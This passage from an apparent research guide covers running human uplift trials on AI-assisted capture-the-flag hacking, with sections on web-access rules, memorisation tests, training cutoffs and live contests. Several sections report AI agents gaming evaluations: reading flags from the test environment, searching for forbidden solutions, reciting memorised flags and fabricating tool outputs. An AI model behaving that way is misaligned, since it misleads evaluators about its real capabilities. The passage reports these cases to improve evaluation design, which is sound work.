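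A list of refused requests shows whether an allow-list is too narrow. If control participants keep trying to open ordinary documentation, the list is blocking something people normally use. Leaks through a block-list are harder to spot because they look like normal browsing. Researchers can search the recorded pages for the flags, but this misses write-ups that leave the flag out. Anthropic (2026) corrected the Claude Opus 4.6 system card after an improved detection system found three unintended solutions that the original had missed on BrowseComp, a test made up of web research questions rather than CTF challenges. Marking those three answers as incorrect lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%.

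It makes sense to test either list before the trial. Someone who doesn't know the solutions can spend twenty minutes per challenge searching for one on a trial machine. Participants could probably find any solution that this person finds.

### An offline library

The researchers can also disconnect every trial machine from the web and give it a local copy of reference material, such as tool manuals, programming documentation, cheat sheets and general tutorials for each category of challenge. Both arms get the same files, and unlike the web, the files don't change between the first participant and the last.

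This restores much of what a ban would take away from the control arm. It's still less realistic than the web, because vaguely worded questions are harder to answer from a folder of manuals than with a search engine, and the folder won't contain forum threads about unusual error messages. Some services, such as FactorDB, are too large to copy in full, so the researchers can offer a substitute tool or leave out the challenges that depend on those services.

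Researchers can check everything in a library, which is a big advantage over the two kinds of list. Tutorials often use old CTF challenges as worked examples, so the researchers should search the files for each challenge's name, flag and distinctive code before the trial. If they miss a solution, a log of opened files will show who saw it. A library does not prevent the recall of memorised solutions.

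### The AI system's own search

Many AI products can search the web themselves. The search usually runs on the provider's servers, so a firewall or block-list on the participant's machine doesn't affect it. A trial that bans the web in both arms might therefore still give the AI arm a way to look up solutions.

Wang and colleagues found that Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60% of 100 sampled questions from a medical benchmark. Those questions are copied unusually widely, so the rate for CTF challenges could be quite different.

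The researchers can prevent web searches by turning search off in the product's settings, or by connecting to the model through a developer interface without giving it a search tool. They should then ask the system for a page published last week and check that it can't fetch the page. During the trial, links in its answers or records of searches would show that search was still on. A product that doesn't show its sources is a poor choice, because nobody can tell afterwards where a solution came from.

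Turning search off also has a drawback: people outside the trial will mostly use AI with search, so the trial may understate what the AI could do for them. If search stays on, the control arm should have the open web. Otherwise the uplift combines the effect of the AI with the effect of having internet access.

### Choosing a policy and wording the rule

The choice depends mainly on whether the challenges are exposed and whether the researchers want to study known flaws or new targets. Both arms should have the same web access, except that AI sites are blocked in the control arm.

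| Situation | Web access for people | AI system's own search | Main remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh challenges | Open web | On | Control participants secretly using AI |
| Exposed challenges standing in for known flaws | Open web, with published solutions allowed | On | The result doesn't apply to new targets |
| Exposed challenges, new targets, supervised machines | Offline library, or an allow-list with fixed packages | Off | Recall in the AI arm, and missing references in the control arm |
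| Exposed challenges, new targets, participants at home | Block-list, plus a rule against using solutions | Off, or on with full logs | Unreported lookup in both arms, and recall in the AI arm |

Participants who may search the web but not use solutions need a rule for what to do when they come across one. CAISI revised its search rule for AI agents on CVE-Bench, which tests them on real software flaws. It had told models not to look up more details about the vulnerability, but thought it reasonable for them to download and inspect the software's source code, as human researchers often do. The new wording permits this and forbids looking up analyses or exploit code "on the internet (or through any tool)". CAISI recommends stating only rules that evaluators intend to enforce, because otherwise the results partly measure who is willing to bend them. An overly strict rule in a human trial would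 similarly handicap the participants who obey it.

The rule also has to cover accidental exposure. OpenAI found that models sometimes came across partial write-ups or a challenge's source code without looking for a solution. Models also read write-ups of different challenges, which OpenAI says shouldn't count as contamination. A participant who has seen part of a write-up can't forget it, so the researchers should record the attempt as exposed, not as an ordinary success or failure. Participants will keep quiet about finding a write-up if reporting it costs them money. Some may pretend to have found one if reporting it lets them skip a hard challenge, so the rule should require the write-up's web address.

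A workable version might read:

> You may search the web for documentation, tools and general techniques, and you may read write-ups of other challenges. Do not search for this challenge by its name, contest, task text or flag, and do not ask an AI system to do so. If you or the AI system finds all or part of a solution to this challenge, close the page and press "Report". Paste the address, say what you saw, and move on to the next challenge. Reporting a solution will not reduce your pay.

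## Testing whether a model already knows a challenge

Search rules don't stop a model from recalling solutions, so researchers can question it about each candidate challenge before the trial and drop the ones it has evidently memorised. They need only a chat window or a developer interface.

Trial organisers should question the exact model version that the AI arm will use, starting a new conversation each time and switching off web search and other tools so that a lookup can't pass for recall. They should ask several times. If a model gives a memorised flag in one answer out of five, a single question misses it 80% of the time, but ten questions all miss it only about 11% of the time. A refusal doesn't count as a negative result, because models sometimes decline anything that looks like hacking. Rewording the request may get an answer.

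### Asking for the flag

The simplest test is to give the model the challenge's name and task text, without any files, and ask for the flag. In *Reveree*, Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026) ran a version of this test on reverse engineering challenges from picoCTF and NYU CTF Bench, using only the descriptions. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the complete flag for 7.4% of the picoCTF challenges, while GPT-5 and OpenAI's coding model Codex gave none. No model gave a complete flag for any of the NYU challenges. The percentages are consistent with a set of 27 picoCTF challenges, in which case 7.4% would be two flags.

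If a flag contains a long random string, a correct answer is close to proof that the model saw the flag in training. Sixteen random hexadecimal characters allow about 18 billion billion combinations, too many to guess. A correct answer doesn't show that the model can solve the challenge, but this hardly matters in a trial because a participant could still submit the flag.

The evidence is much weaker if the flag is easy to guess. Many flags are readable phrases that name the technique or joke about the task text. Some beginners' cryptography challenges print the encrypted flag in the task text, so a model can decode it without any files. Partial matches are even less reliable. Benkraouda and colleagues also counted answers that shared at least four consecutive characters with the real flag, and on this measure Opus 4.7 recalled 25.9% of the picoCTF flags. But a model that had never seen Night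 Ferry might read "Passengers may only see their own tickets", guess `flag{passengers_only}`, and match the "pass" in `flag{nobody_checked_my_boarding_pass}`.

Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, measured how often predictable text causes false positives of this kind. Anand gave seven models the opening of mathematics problems and checked whether they completed the text word for word. On a contest newer than all the models, they did this in 6.2% of cases when given the first 80% of a problem, and in none when given 60% or less. Many of these problems end in a stock request such as "Find m+n", which a model can supply without having seen the problem.

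Anand's remedy was to compare each model with models from other families and discount any match that the others could also produce. A trial team can do the same with flags, although several current models may have memorised the same flag. A better comparison is a model whose training cutoff predates the challenge. If that model also gets the flag, the flag is guessable. Participants might guess it too, so the team should drop the challenge whether the flag was memorised or guessed.

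A negative result proves much less. Anand cites earlier work in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60% of each problem in a well-known benchmark and reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of them. A model that DeepSeek made by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B further did so for only 2.6%. The newer model may have kept the benefit of having seen the problems while losing the ability to recite them, though Anand says the result doesn't prove this.

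Exposure doesn't always leave usable memory. *BenchChecker* (2026) looked at cases where leading AI systems failed to fix software bugs even though they had seen the fixes. In 16 of 30 such failures, the system couldn't locate the faulty code. So a model that can't give a flag may never have seen the challenge, or may have seen it and kept nothing useful. It may also remember something that the question didn't bring out, and only this would distort a trial.

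### Asking for the solution with the files withheld

The researchers should next ask the model how to solve the challenge, still without giving it the files. Somebody who knows the solution then has to judge whether the answer contains anything the model couldn't have worked out from the task text.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, used a staged version of this test on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software bugs. They gave each model a bug's identifier and a small part of its description, then revealed more of the description round by round. The model never saw the code or the fix. Experts graded the details it added. The lowest grade meant it added nothing, the middle grades meant it named the affected files or described the logic of the repair, and the highest meant it gave the text of the actual fix. For every model, more than 65% of the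 bugs produced clear evidence of a leak, and more than 18% reached the highest grade. The 18% figure is better evidence of memory, because a model can often guess a file name from a bug report.

The same grading works for CTF challenges. A model asked about Night Ferry might suggest changing the ticket number to see somebody else's ticket. This is the right method, but a model could easily guess it from the task text, which mentions other people's tickets. If the model adds that the captain's ticket is number 1 and that the flag is in the remarks box, it has probably seen a write-up.

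Incidental details are the most useful for testing whether a model already knows a challenge, because nobody can derive them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an automated test in which Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, although the bug doesn't determine how the comment is worded. In a CTF challenge, the equivalent might be an odd variable name, a password in a configuration file or a joke in the source code.

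In that test, GPT-5 was given the real fix and questioned each of three other models, including Opus 4.5, for up to 15 turns to try to get details from them. A judge model graded every answer for new information. Whenever it found strong evidence of memorisation, another judge checked that GPT-5's questions hadn't revealed too much. A human questioner who knows the solution needs the same check, since it's easy to ask a leading question without noticing.

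Models also make up files and command outputs when they have none. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026) describes an earlier finding that a model may write out both its own actions and the "observations" they supposedly produced, without interacting with the challenge. These invented outputs sometimes contained real file contents or a memorised flag, so researchers should compare them with the real files before dismissing them.

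This test can miss knowledge that a model recalls only while working on a task. While fixing one bug, GPT-5.2 mentioned in its reasoning a parameter that the hidden tests required but the task text didn't clearly call for. It correctly linked the parameter to a particular release of the software. Opening a challenge's files may similarly remind a model of a write-up that it didn't recall from the name and task text.

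### Changing the name

If the model gives a flag or a suspicious detail, the researchers can ask again without mentioning the contest and with an invented name for the challenge. A flag that appears only with the real name is good evidence of memory, provided that the name contains no clue. "Back to the Past", unlike "Night Ferry", hints at the solution, which is to look through the site's editing history. A model might do worse without that hint even if it had memorised nothing.

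If a model gives the correct flag under both the challenge's real name and a substitute, it may be recognising the task text, or the flag may be guessable. The researchers can then reword the text as well. They can also attach the real name to the text of a different challenge. If the model replies with the named challenge's flag, it has almost certainly memorised it.

If neither change makes any difference, that doesn't clear the challenge, because the distinctive part may be a number, an address or an encrypted message that the new wording has kept. (Benkraouda and colleagues also reran agents on renamed challenges and found lower solve rates, but that is a test of the whole solving process rather than of recall.)

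### Flags that belong to other challenges

The team should also keep the model's wrong answers and search them for flags, addresses and file names from the other candidate challenges and from public benchmarks. If an answer contains a flag from another challenge, the model probably remembered it or the setup is faulty, because nothing in the current task leads to that flag. This is evidence that the model already knows the other challenge, and a reason to test the rest of that challenge's set more thoroughly.

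*Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, published by Palisade Research in 2024, describes an agent that solved 95% of the InterCode-CTF tasks it attempted, against 72% in the best earlier work. The researchers suspected that memorised solutions were responsible. A version of the agent that used GPT-3.5 Turbo sometimes produced flags for unrelated tasks when it was stuck. In another case, an agent working on Task 16 visited a web address that belonged to Task 54 and returned Task 54's flag. It seems to have remembered the address and found the flag on the site.

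The researchers then told their agent to submit flags without solving the tasks, and gave it up to 12 turns per task. It got nine flags, seven of them within two turns. They thought those seven tasks might be easy, and the same agent design often needed only one or two turns to actually solve a challenge. Two of the seven tasks were the same challenge listed twice in the benchmark, so the nine flags came from eight different challenges.

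An agent told not to solve a task can still read an easy answer in a file, so if it could open the files, a quick flag could have come from either memory or the task itself. Withholding the files would have removed most of this ambiguity. The researchers said the experiment had not resolved their concerns about cases like Task 16. They concluded that the training data probably contained part of InterCode-CTF, but they couldn't confirm that it contained all of it. They still believed their improvements to the agent were genuine.

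### Telling an agent not to use what it knows

Lee and colleagues tried to estimate how much an agent relied on memory by comparing runs with and without an instruction not to use pre-trained knowledge. They first ran D-CIPHER without web search on the same 180 challenges from NYU CTF Bench. They then repeated the runs with the instruction quoted earlier, which ended, "Rely only on your own reasoning."

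| Model | Solved with the usual prompt | Solved with the added instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 26 of 180 | 17 of 180 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23 of 180 | 18 of 180 |
| Both | 49 of 360 | 35 of 360 |

Lee and colleagues infer that a significant part of the agent's success probably came from recalling or reconstructing known solutions. But an instruction not to use known solutions can't remove what the model learned in training, and nobody can check whether an idea came from a remembered write-up. The agent may also have followed the instruction too broadly, avoiding ordinary security knowledge or giving up earlier. Lee and colleagues also meant the instruction to discourage web lookups, so even a real effect might not be due entirely to memory.

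A similar instruction in another experiment did not reduce honest solves overall. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on 23 Cybench challenges and forbade them to search for solutions or read flags from the test environment. Under the strictest wording, solves without any sign of cheating rose from 26.1% to 34.4%. This is some evidence that a warning needn't lower effort, but it isn't a close comparison because the instruction named particular actions, which a model can avoid more easily than using what it already knows. Some of the extra honest solves also replaced cheated ones, and the total number of correct flags fell from 210 to 185.

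Chance could explain part of the drop that Lee and colleagues found. Agents often solve a challenge in one run and fail it in the next. Kouremetis and colleagues found that 18.9% of outcomes changed between prompts even without cheating. The totals of 49 and 35 don't show how many individual results changed. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 4% of the time if 27 solves disappeared and 13 new ones appeared, and about 9% of the time if 37 disappeared and 23 appeared.

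The experiment needed a set of fresh challenges for comparison. If the same instruction had also reduced solves on those by a third, lower effort would have been the likely explanation. Without that comparison, the 14 lost solves are suggestive, but they don't measure memorised solutions or show which challenges a trial team should drop.

This result is also easy to confuse with the one on web search. The 71 lookups by the agent with web search are wrongly listed in a table in the survey by He and colleagues as "memorization events" detected by Lee and colleagues.

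### Why remembered methods are harder to detect

Flags are arbitrary, so a model that correctly gives a long one must have got it from somewhere. A correct method is harder to interpret, as with Back to the Past, because a model that remembers the method may give the same answer as a good solver.

Training data can also contain a challenge's solution method in many forms. *Excess Separability* (2026) lists exact copies of a test item, paraphrases, the item's source document and later discussions of the benchmark, all of which can raise scores. Searches for matching text miss the paraphrases. Write-ups of one CTF challenge may explain the same trick in different ways, and some will leave out the flag. A model trained on them could have learned the method and still fail the flag test.

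The two results on NYU CTF Bench may differ because models remembered the methods but not the flags. Benkraouda and colleagues found almost no recall of the flags, while the prompt test gave weak evidence that agents were drawing on known solutions. But the studies also used different models, and Benkraouda and colleagues tested only reverse engineering challenges.

Asking for incidental details sometimes reveals that a model has memorised the method, since a model that can reproduce an unusual variable name was probably trained on the steps as well. The test misses a model that retained only the main idea, which is nearly the whole solution for a short challenge like Night Ferry.

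### Which detection methods work through an ordinary interface

Researchers have developed many other tests for memorised material, but trial teams can't use most of them on closed models. The developers don't publish the training data, so outsiders can't search it for a write-up. Some tests check whether a model assigns unusually high probability to the words of a test item, but many commercial interfaces don't provide those probabilities. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) cites systematic evaluations in which such signals were often weak even when researchers had the probabilities. *Excess Separability* proposes a method that needs access to the model's internal activity.

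*Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews methods that need only the model's text output. These include having the model fill in a name hidden in a passage, continue a passage from its opening, or pick out the original wording from among paraphrases. A trial team could adapt the last method by showing the model the real flag beside three invented ones in the same style. Guessing would succeed a quarter of the time. This test might reveal that the model remembers the flag even if it can't produce it unprompted, but it also discloses the flag to the model's provider, so it's unsuitable for a private challenge.

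| Method | What it needs | Usable on a closed model? |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the flag | Repeated questions and an older model for comparison | Yes |
| Asking for the solution without files | Somebody who knows the solution | Yes |
| Continuing the task text or a write-up | A long, unpredictable remainder | Yes, but only a positive result means much |
| Picking out the real flag | Convincing invented flags | Yes, if the flag is already public |
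| Measuring word probabilities | Probabilities for text the team supplies | Usually not |
| Searching the training data | The training data | No |
| Examining internal activity | The model itself | No |

Newer training methods make detection harder. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, trained models on half of the questions in six mathematics and science benchmarks, then tested whether ten detectors could tell the two halves apart. One common detector scored about 75% at first, where 50% is no better than chance. Its score fell to about 61% after a short period of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises problems and is rewarded for correct answers, but the model's benchmark results were still 7 percentage points too high.

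When they instead added the benchmark questions at the end of a reasoning model's training, almost every detector scored close to 50%. The two that needed only text output averaged between 50% and 57%. These were small models, and large commercial models may retain more exact text, so direct questions could work better on them. Even a good detector of this kind may not help much with choosing challenges because, as Milner and colleagues point out, existing detectors use statistics for a whole benchmark and do not assess individual solves.

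Comparing solve rates on challenges with and without public solutions also requires only ordinary access to the model. *AICrypto* (2025) compared 85 cryptography challenges that had official solutions online with 65 that did not. Models did no better on those with solutions, and tended to do worse. This is mildly reassuring, but the challenges with solutions may have been harder, and some of those without official solutions may have had unofficial write-ups.

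*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) argues that careful test design works better than detection, and the results above support this for trials. The recall questions are still worth asking because they take little effort and one recited flag is enough to reject a challenge. If a model recites 3 flags out of 40, it remembers at least 7.5% of them. After the team drops those three challenges, the model may still remember some of the other 37, so the trial's records should list them as "no recall found".

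## Choosing challenges released after a model's training cutoff

Questioning a model can't show that it hasn't already seen a challenge's solution, so dates are a better basis for choosing challenges. But researchers have to know when the model's training data ended and when the challenge first appeared, and both dates are harder to establish than they look.

### Selecting by date

A team that wants challenges newer than the model can follow these steps:

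1. List every model that the AI arm could end up using, including any update that might arrive before the last session.
2. Look up each model's training data cutoff and take the latest. If the developer gives only a month, count to the end of it. If the developer gives no cutoff, use the release date.
3. Add a margin of a few months, or use the date on which the newest model on the list came out, if that is sooner.
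4. Date each challenge by its first public appearance anywhere, and keep only those that appeared after the date from step 3.
5. Search for write-ups and for earlier versions of the same challenge.
6. Repeat the search, and check the list of models again, on the day the trial starts.

In *BioStudyBench*, Li, Karim and Gensbigler (2026) applied much the same procedure to biomedical research. They tested eight models with stated cutoffs between September 2025 and June 2026, so they used only studies first published in or after July 2026. They dated each study by its earliest appearance, which removed 95 candidates already online as preprints. The final set has 25 tasks, and any model with a cutoff after September 2026 may have seen the underlying studies in training.

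It matters that the cutoff used is the latest among the models tested. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) has a "post-cutoff" portion that starts on 1 May 2026, which is late enough for six of its nine models but not for the three with June cutoffs. *WorldReasoner* (2026), a forecasting test, instead drops a question only for models whose training data might include the outcome. That works for a benchmark, but in a trial, participants with an older model would attempt challenges that participants with a newer one skipped. There would also be no right set of challenges for the control arm, which has no model. A trial team should therefore drop a challenge for all participants if any model might have been trained on its solution.

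There should be enough new challenges to choose from. Lee and colleagues counted 192 online contests on CTFtime between January and August 2025, about 24 a month, and the five they used had between 16 and 55 challenges each. Even a single month probably yields several hundred challenges, before the team removes those that are unsuitable or too hard.

### How far to trust a stated cutoff

Developers publish cutoffs to warn users that a model's answers may be out of date. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that cutoffs are not meant to separate test questions from training data, and do not guarantee that a model lacks later information.

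Mistaking a model's "reliable" cutoff for its training cutoff can let in months of write-ups. The comparison table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists February 2025 as the reliable cutoff for Claude Haiku 4.5, but Anthropic trained that model on data up to July 2025.

*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure models' training cutoffs by asking each model 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and looking for dates after which the answers suddenly got worse.

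| Model | Cutoff stated by the developer | Cutoff given by the model itself | Dates at which answers got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | September 2021 | September 2021 | September 2021 and April 2022 |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024 and January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 and December 2024 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

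Asking a model for its cutoff is no use. For most of the models with a stated cutoff, the last drop came at or before that date, which is mildly reassuring. However, GPT-3.5 Turbo seems to contain some information about the seven months after its stated cutoff.

An early drop does not justify admitting older challenges. The method finds when a model's knowledge of the news becomes thin. A small amount of newer training data would hardly change the average, but a single write-up is enough to expose a challenge. News may also be a poor guide to other material. *Dated Data* (2024) found that a model's knowledge of a particular source can end at a very different date from the reported cutoff.

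Developers first train a model on a huge body of text (pretraining) and then adjust its behaviour with further examples and feedback (post-training), which are another source of newer data. According to Paleka and colleagues, a stated cutoff may cover only the pretraining data, while user preference data collected afterwards adds a small amount of newer information. Anthropic says that Claude Sonnet 5.5 went through "substantial post-training" and that its training data may include user feedback and bug reports. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that separate training stages may explain why some models' answers get worse at two different dates. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) uses an advertised cutoff as a selection criterion but doesn't treat it as proof about post-training data. This matters for hacking in particular because a developer could use recent CTF challenges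 as practice tasks in post-training.

Direct evidence that a model has information from after its stated cutoff is limited. Paleka and colleagues told GPT-4o, which has a stated cutoff of October 2023, that its cutoff was November 2023. It then gave the correct date, 15 November, for a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. But the press had discussed the visit in October, and the researchers accept that the model might have guessed the day.

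They recommend a margin of a few months after the cutoff, and note that a model's release date is a strict upper limit on the date of its training data, because most developers don't change a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) after releasing it. Using the release date can also exclude fewer challenges. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has a June 2026 cutoff and came out on 1 September, so this rule excludes two months of challenges, fewer than a three-month margin would. For Claude Fable 5, with a January 2026 cutoff and a release on 9 June, it excludes more than four months. A developer can still add later facts to the standing instructions that a chat product gives its model, but those are unlikely to contain the solution to a CTF challenge.

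### Finding a challenge's first appearance

Organisers often upload their challenges to a public repository weeks or months after the contest. A team that uses the upload date will think an old challenge is new. The contest date is safer, and organisers announce it in advance.

Dates on write-ups are less reliable. Paleka and colleagues found that people update web pages without changing the publication date, and that search engines often don't know when a page first went up. Li and colleagues found records dated 1 January only because information was missing. A write-up that seems to predate the contest may have the wrong date, but it's worth opening to check.

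A challenge can also be older than its contest. Its author may have used it in a qualifying round or at another event, or based it on a flaw in real software. Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues (2026), in *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions*, say that it is common for a researcher who finds a vulnerability in a live product to recreate it as a challenge so that others can learn the trick. The original bug report may have been public for a year. If it includes code that works on the challenge with little change, the solution was public before anybody played the challenge. Searching for the name of the contest won't find that report, so the team should also search for the software, its version and the type of flaw.

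The team should save the challenge files early, because contest servers close. When Lee and colleagues checked NYU CTF Bench, they couldn't rebuild five challenges because essential files were gone.

### One challenge and two models

Suppose a contest takes place on 10 May 2026 and players post write-ups on 12 May. A research team picks a challenge from it for a trial that runs from 17 August to the end of September. The AI arm starts with model A, which has a January cutoff. On 1 September the provider replaces it with model B, which has a June cutoff. (Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 have these cutoffs, and Fable 5.1 came out on that day.)

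| | No web access | Open web |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, until 31 August | Fresh | Exposed, because both arms can look up the write-ups |
| Model B, from 1 September | Exposed in the AI arm, because model B may recall the write-ups | Exposed to lookup in both arms and to recall in the AI arm |

The freshness of the one fresh combination also depends on model A's stated cutoff being right and on no participant having played in the contest. Open web access would have been harmless only if the trial had taken place before 12 May.

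Without web access, the switch to model B adds leaks only to the AI arm. In the running example, people solve 20% of fresh challenges without AI and 35% with it. If every challenge in the trial comes from this contest and model B recalls the solution to 30% of them, the AI arm's solve rate rises to 54.5% after the switch. If half of the sessions take place after 1 September, the measured uplift is nearly 25 percentage points instead of 15, even if model B is no better at hacking than model A. If model B is better, the researchers cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from skill and how much from memory.

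The simplest remedy is to stay with model A. Developer interfaces usually let researchers name an exact model version, and old versions stay available for some time. Anthropic has promised not to retire Fable 5 before 9 June 2027. A consumer chat product may not offer this choice, in which case the team can stop using the affected challenges in both arms on the day of the switch.

Testing only an old model makes a trial less useful, because readers mostly want to know about current ones. Anthropic lists a cutoff of June 2026 for its newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 30 April 2026. A team that allowed all of these models in a trial in December 2026 would start from the end of June, add three months, and use challenges from October and November. Those challenges would be newer than the models' training data, but players would already have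 posted write-ups of many of them, so the trial would still need one of the search rules described earlier.

### New challenges with old tricks

A model may have read the solution to a challenge that was released after its training cutoff. Suppose a contest in October 2026 includes a web challenge called Lost Luggage, in which each bag has a numbered claim page and the flag is on page 1. A model with a June cutoff has read nothing about Lost Luggage, but it will solve it at once if it has read about Night Ferry, which has the same solution.

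Knowing how to exploit a mistake that real sites also make is technique rather than a leak. If the author had instead reused an unusual home-made cipher from an older challenge and changed only the flag, an old write-up would contain the whole solution, and knowing it would be useless against any real system. To catch such cases, someone who knows the field should compare each candidate with earlier challenges by the same author and from the same contest.

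Challenges released after the cutoff often reuse old techniques. Macaulay and colleagues report that easy and medium cryptography challenges mostly rely on well-known attacks, which models are good at recognising. They also report that in binary exploitation, the most common types of challenge have the most write-ups. A set of recent challenges can therefore still favour the AI arm. The resulting uplift is real for targets with textbook flaws, but it is weaker evidence of uplift on unusual ones.

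Li and colleagues show that a model can use general knowledge to predict findings published after its training cutoff. They gave GPT-6 Sol only the research questions from 2,131 papers published after its cutoff. It reported no knowledge of 85% of the findings, yet where a study had found an effect, it correctly predicted the direction and statistical significance 83% of the time. The researchers then favoured questions whose answers the model couldn't predict. A trial team shouldn't copy this step, because dropping every challenge that the model can solve from the task text would remove the challenges on which AI helps most, and the measured uplift would be too low.

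### Agents in live contests and on an old benchmark

Lee and colleagues built their system, CTFusion, to test agents on challenges while a contest is still running, when no write-up should exist. Registering every agent as a separate team would have spoiled the contest by filling the scoreboard with AI entries. But if all the agents had simply shared an account, the first to solve a challenge would have closed it for the others.

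They registered one team and put a proxy, a program that relays messages, between the agents and the contest site. The proxy keeps a separate record for each agent, so a challenge solved by one agent still appears unsolved to the others. It passes only the first correct flag for each challenge to the organisers and checks later submissions itself. The scoreboard therefore shows one team that solves each challenge at most once.

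Researchers entered five contests in July and August 2025: CubeCTF, UIUCTF, WWCTF, SekaiCTF and scriptCTF. They combined three models with two agent designs and allowed three attempts per challenge, at about $3 each. On average, the agents solved 6.3% of the live challenges. Under the same limits, they solved 14.4% of 180 challenges from NYU CTF Bench, which date from 2017 to 2023.

If the two sets were equally hard, the formula given earlier implies that the agents had usable memories of about 9% of the old challenges. That is believable, but it is also believable that the live challenges were harder. CTFtime gives each contest a weight based on participation, results and votes, which players treat as a rough guide to difficulty. The average weight was 39.6 for the live contests and 31.6 for the older ones. Lee and colleagues regard these as broadly comparable, but the difference is consistent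 with harder live contests, which would help explain the gap. A weight for a whole contest is also weak evidence of how hard its individual challenges are.

Work on forecasting suggests how a later study could separate the effect of memorisation from that of difficulty. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) compared predictions about events before and after the models' cutoffs, using a score for which lower is better. Human forecasters scored 0.232 on the earlier questions and 0.243 on the later ones, so the two sets were about equally hard for people. The models averaged 0.11 on the earlier questions and 0.24 on the later ones. Each model got worse at its own cutoff (September 2024 for GPT-5.1 and January 2025 for DeepSeek-V3.2), which a general rise in difficulty wouldn't explain.

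A CTF study could compare how unaided people do on the old and new challenges, or it could run models with different cutoffs on contests spread over a year or two. The data from Lee and colleagues don't allow the second comparison, because the cutoffs of all three models fall between the last NYU challenge and the first live contest.

The models ranked in the same order on both sets, with GPT-4.1 first, Gemini 2.5 Flash second and Claude 3.5 Sonnet third. Lee and colleagues take this to mean that an old benchmark exaggerates scores but can still rank models, though I would not put much weight on that interpretation.

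The percentages imply 176 live challenges, on which the three models had only 26, 22 and 18 solves across both agent designs. With one design, Gemini came first and the other two models tied.

These rates also don't measure how current agents perform. Macaulay and colleagues say their own agent solved twenty challenges from a beginners' university contest in under ten minutes. They also report that at the DiceCTF 2026 qualifiers, AI solved almost all of the binary exploitation category, which players regard as one of the hardest anywhere.

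### Running a human trial at a live contest

A live contest suits an uplift trial if its challenges are new, because neither recall nor lookup can then supply a solution, and both arms can use the open web. Some organisers also forbid players to post solutions before the contest ends, as Hack Club FERI does in its *Rules*. But live contests can reuse old challenges. OWASP's *The Fine Print* sets out the rules of a contest built on Juice Shop, WebGoat and four other training applications, several of which have had public walkthroughs for years.

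The first practical difficulty is scheduling. The contests that Lee and colleagues entered lasted about two days each. Every participant has to be available that weekend, and if the AI system fails on Saturday, the team can't repeat the session a month later under the same conditions.

The organisers' rules may also rule out a trial's AI arm. LakeCTF's *The no-LLM policy* bans generative AI in any form, including autocomplete. One of the organisers of RITSEC's 2026 contest writes in sylvie.fyi's *ritsec 2026* (2026) that its rules forbade using AI to solve challenges autonomously, so an AI arm there would at least have had to exclude agents. OWASP, by contrast, encourages AI tools. Even where AI is allowed, a research team needs the organisers' consent. A proxy like the one in CTFusion could keep dozens of participants from crowding the scoreboard, but a shared account would break the rules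 of an individual contest such as Hack Club FERI's.

The people who enter are not a random sample either. In a contest that Tang and colleagues hosted and studied, 41 of the 95 competitors volunteered for the study. Researchers can still assign volunteers to arms at random, but they have to persuade them to accept their assignments. One organiser told Macaulay and colleagues that senior players refuse to compete unless AI is banned, and a player told them that a human-only division at one event drew little interest because nothing rewarded entering it. Senior players might therefore drop out of the AI arm, and ambitious players might drop out of the control arm or secretly use AI. Paying participants by their rank within their own arm would reduce the problem in the control arm.

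Nobody outside the organising team knows how hard the challenges are until the contest opens, so researchers can't choose a suitable range of difficulty or try the challenges out on a few people first. If the set is too easy for people with AI, or too hard for everybody, the researchers will have used up their participants and learned little. Macaulay and colleagues report that the top team at the Insomni'hack contest solved 27 of 30 challenges using AI. One of the three it missed required players to manipulate the organisers in person.

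Researchers can avoid many of these problems by waiting until the contest is over and using its challenges in a supervised trial with an offline library. Choosing challenges released after the model's training cutoff helps prevent recall, and restricting searches to the library helps prevent participants from looking up solutions. The researchers can also choose the day, participants and challenges, and see how many teams solved each challenge. In 2026 those counts are a poor guide to what people can do alone, since so many teams use AI. Contests that restrict it may give better ones. LakeCTF bans AI, so it can't host an AI arm, but its scoreboard should be closer to unaided human performance than most, if players kept to the rule. EPFL, the Swiss university that hosts it, quotes competitors who welcomed the ban. The separate division described in UMassCTF's *"Old Fashioned" Division* (2026),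 which the organisers created in response to autonomous agents, could serve the same purpose.

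## Commissioning private challenges or altering public ones, and what each costs

A trial team that selects challenges by date has to take whatever contest authors wrote, and players usually post solutions soon after the contest. The team can avoid both problems by commissioning private challenges, which authors write for the trial and don't publish, but this costs far more than selecting by date. Altering public challenges is cheaper than commissioning new ones, but the model may still have memorised something useful about the originals.

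### How to commission a challenge

Commissioning a challenge starts with a specification. METR, a research organisation that measures how well AI agents carry out long tasks, used to pay outside authors for test tasks. METR's *Specification* lists what an author should settle before building anything, including what the task tests, what the solver will have available, the steps to a solution, the likely sticking points, and how long a person would need. For an uplift trial, the specification should also state roughly what share of unaided participants ought to solve the challenge, since a challenge that everybody solves in both arms cannot measure uplift.

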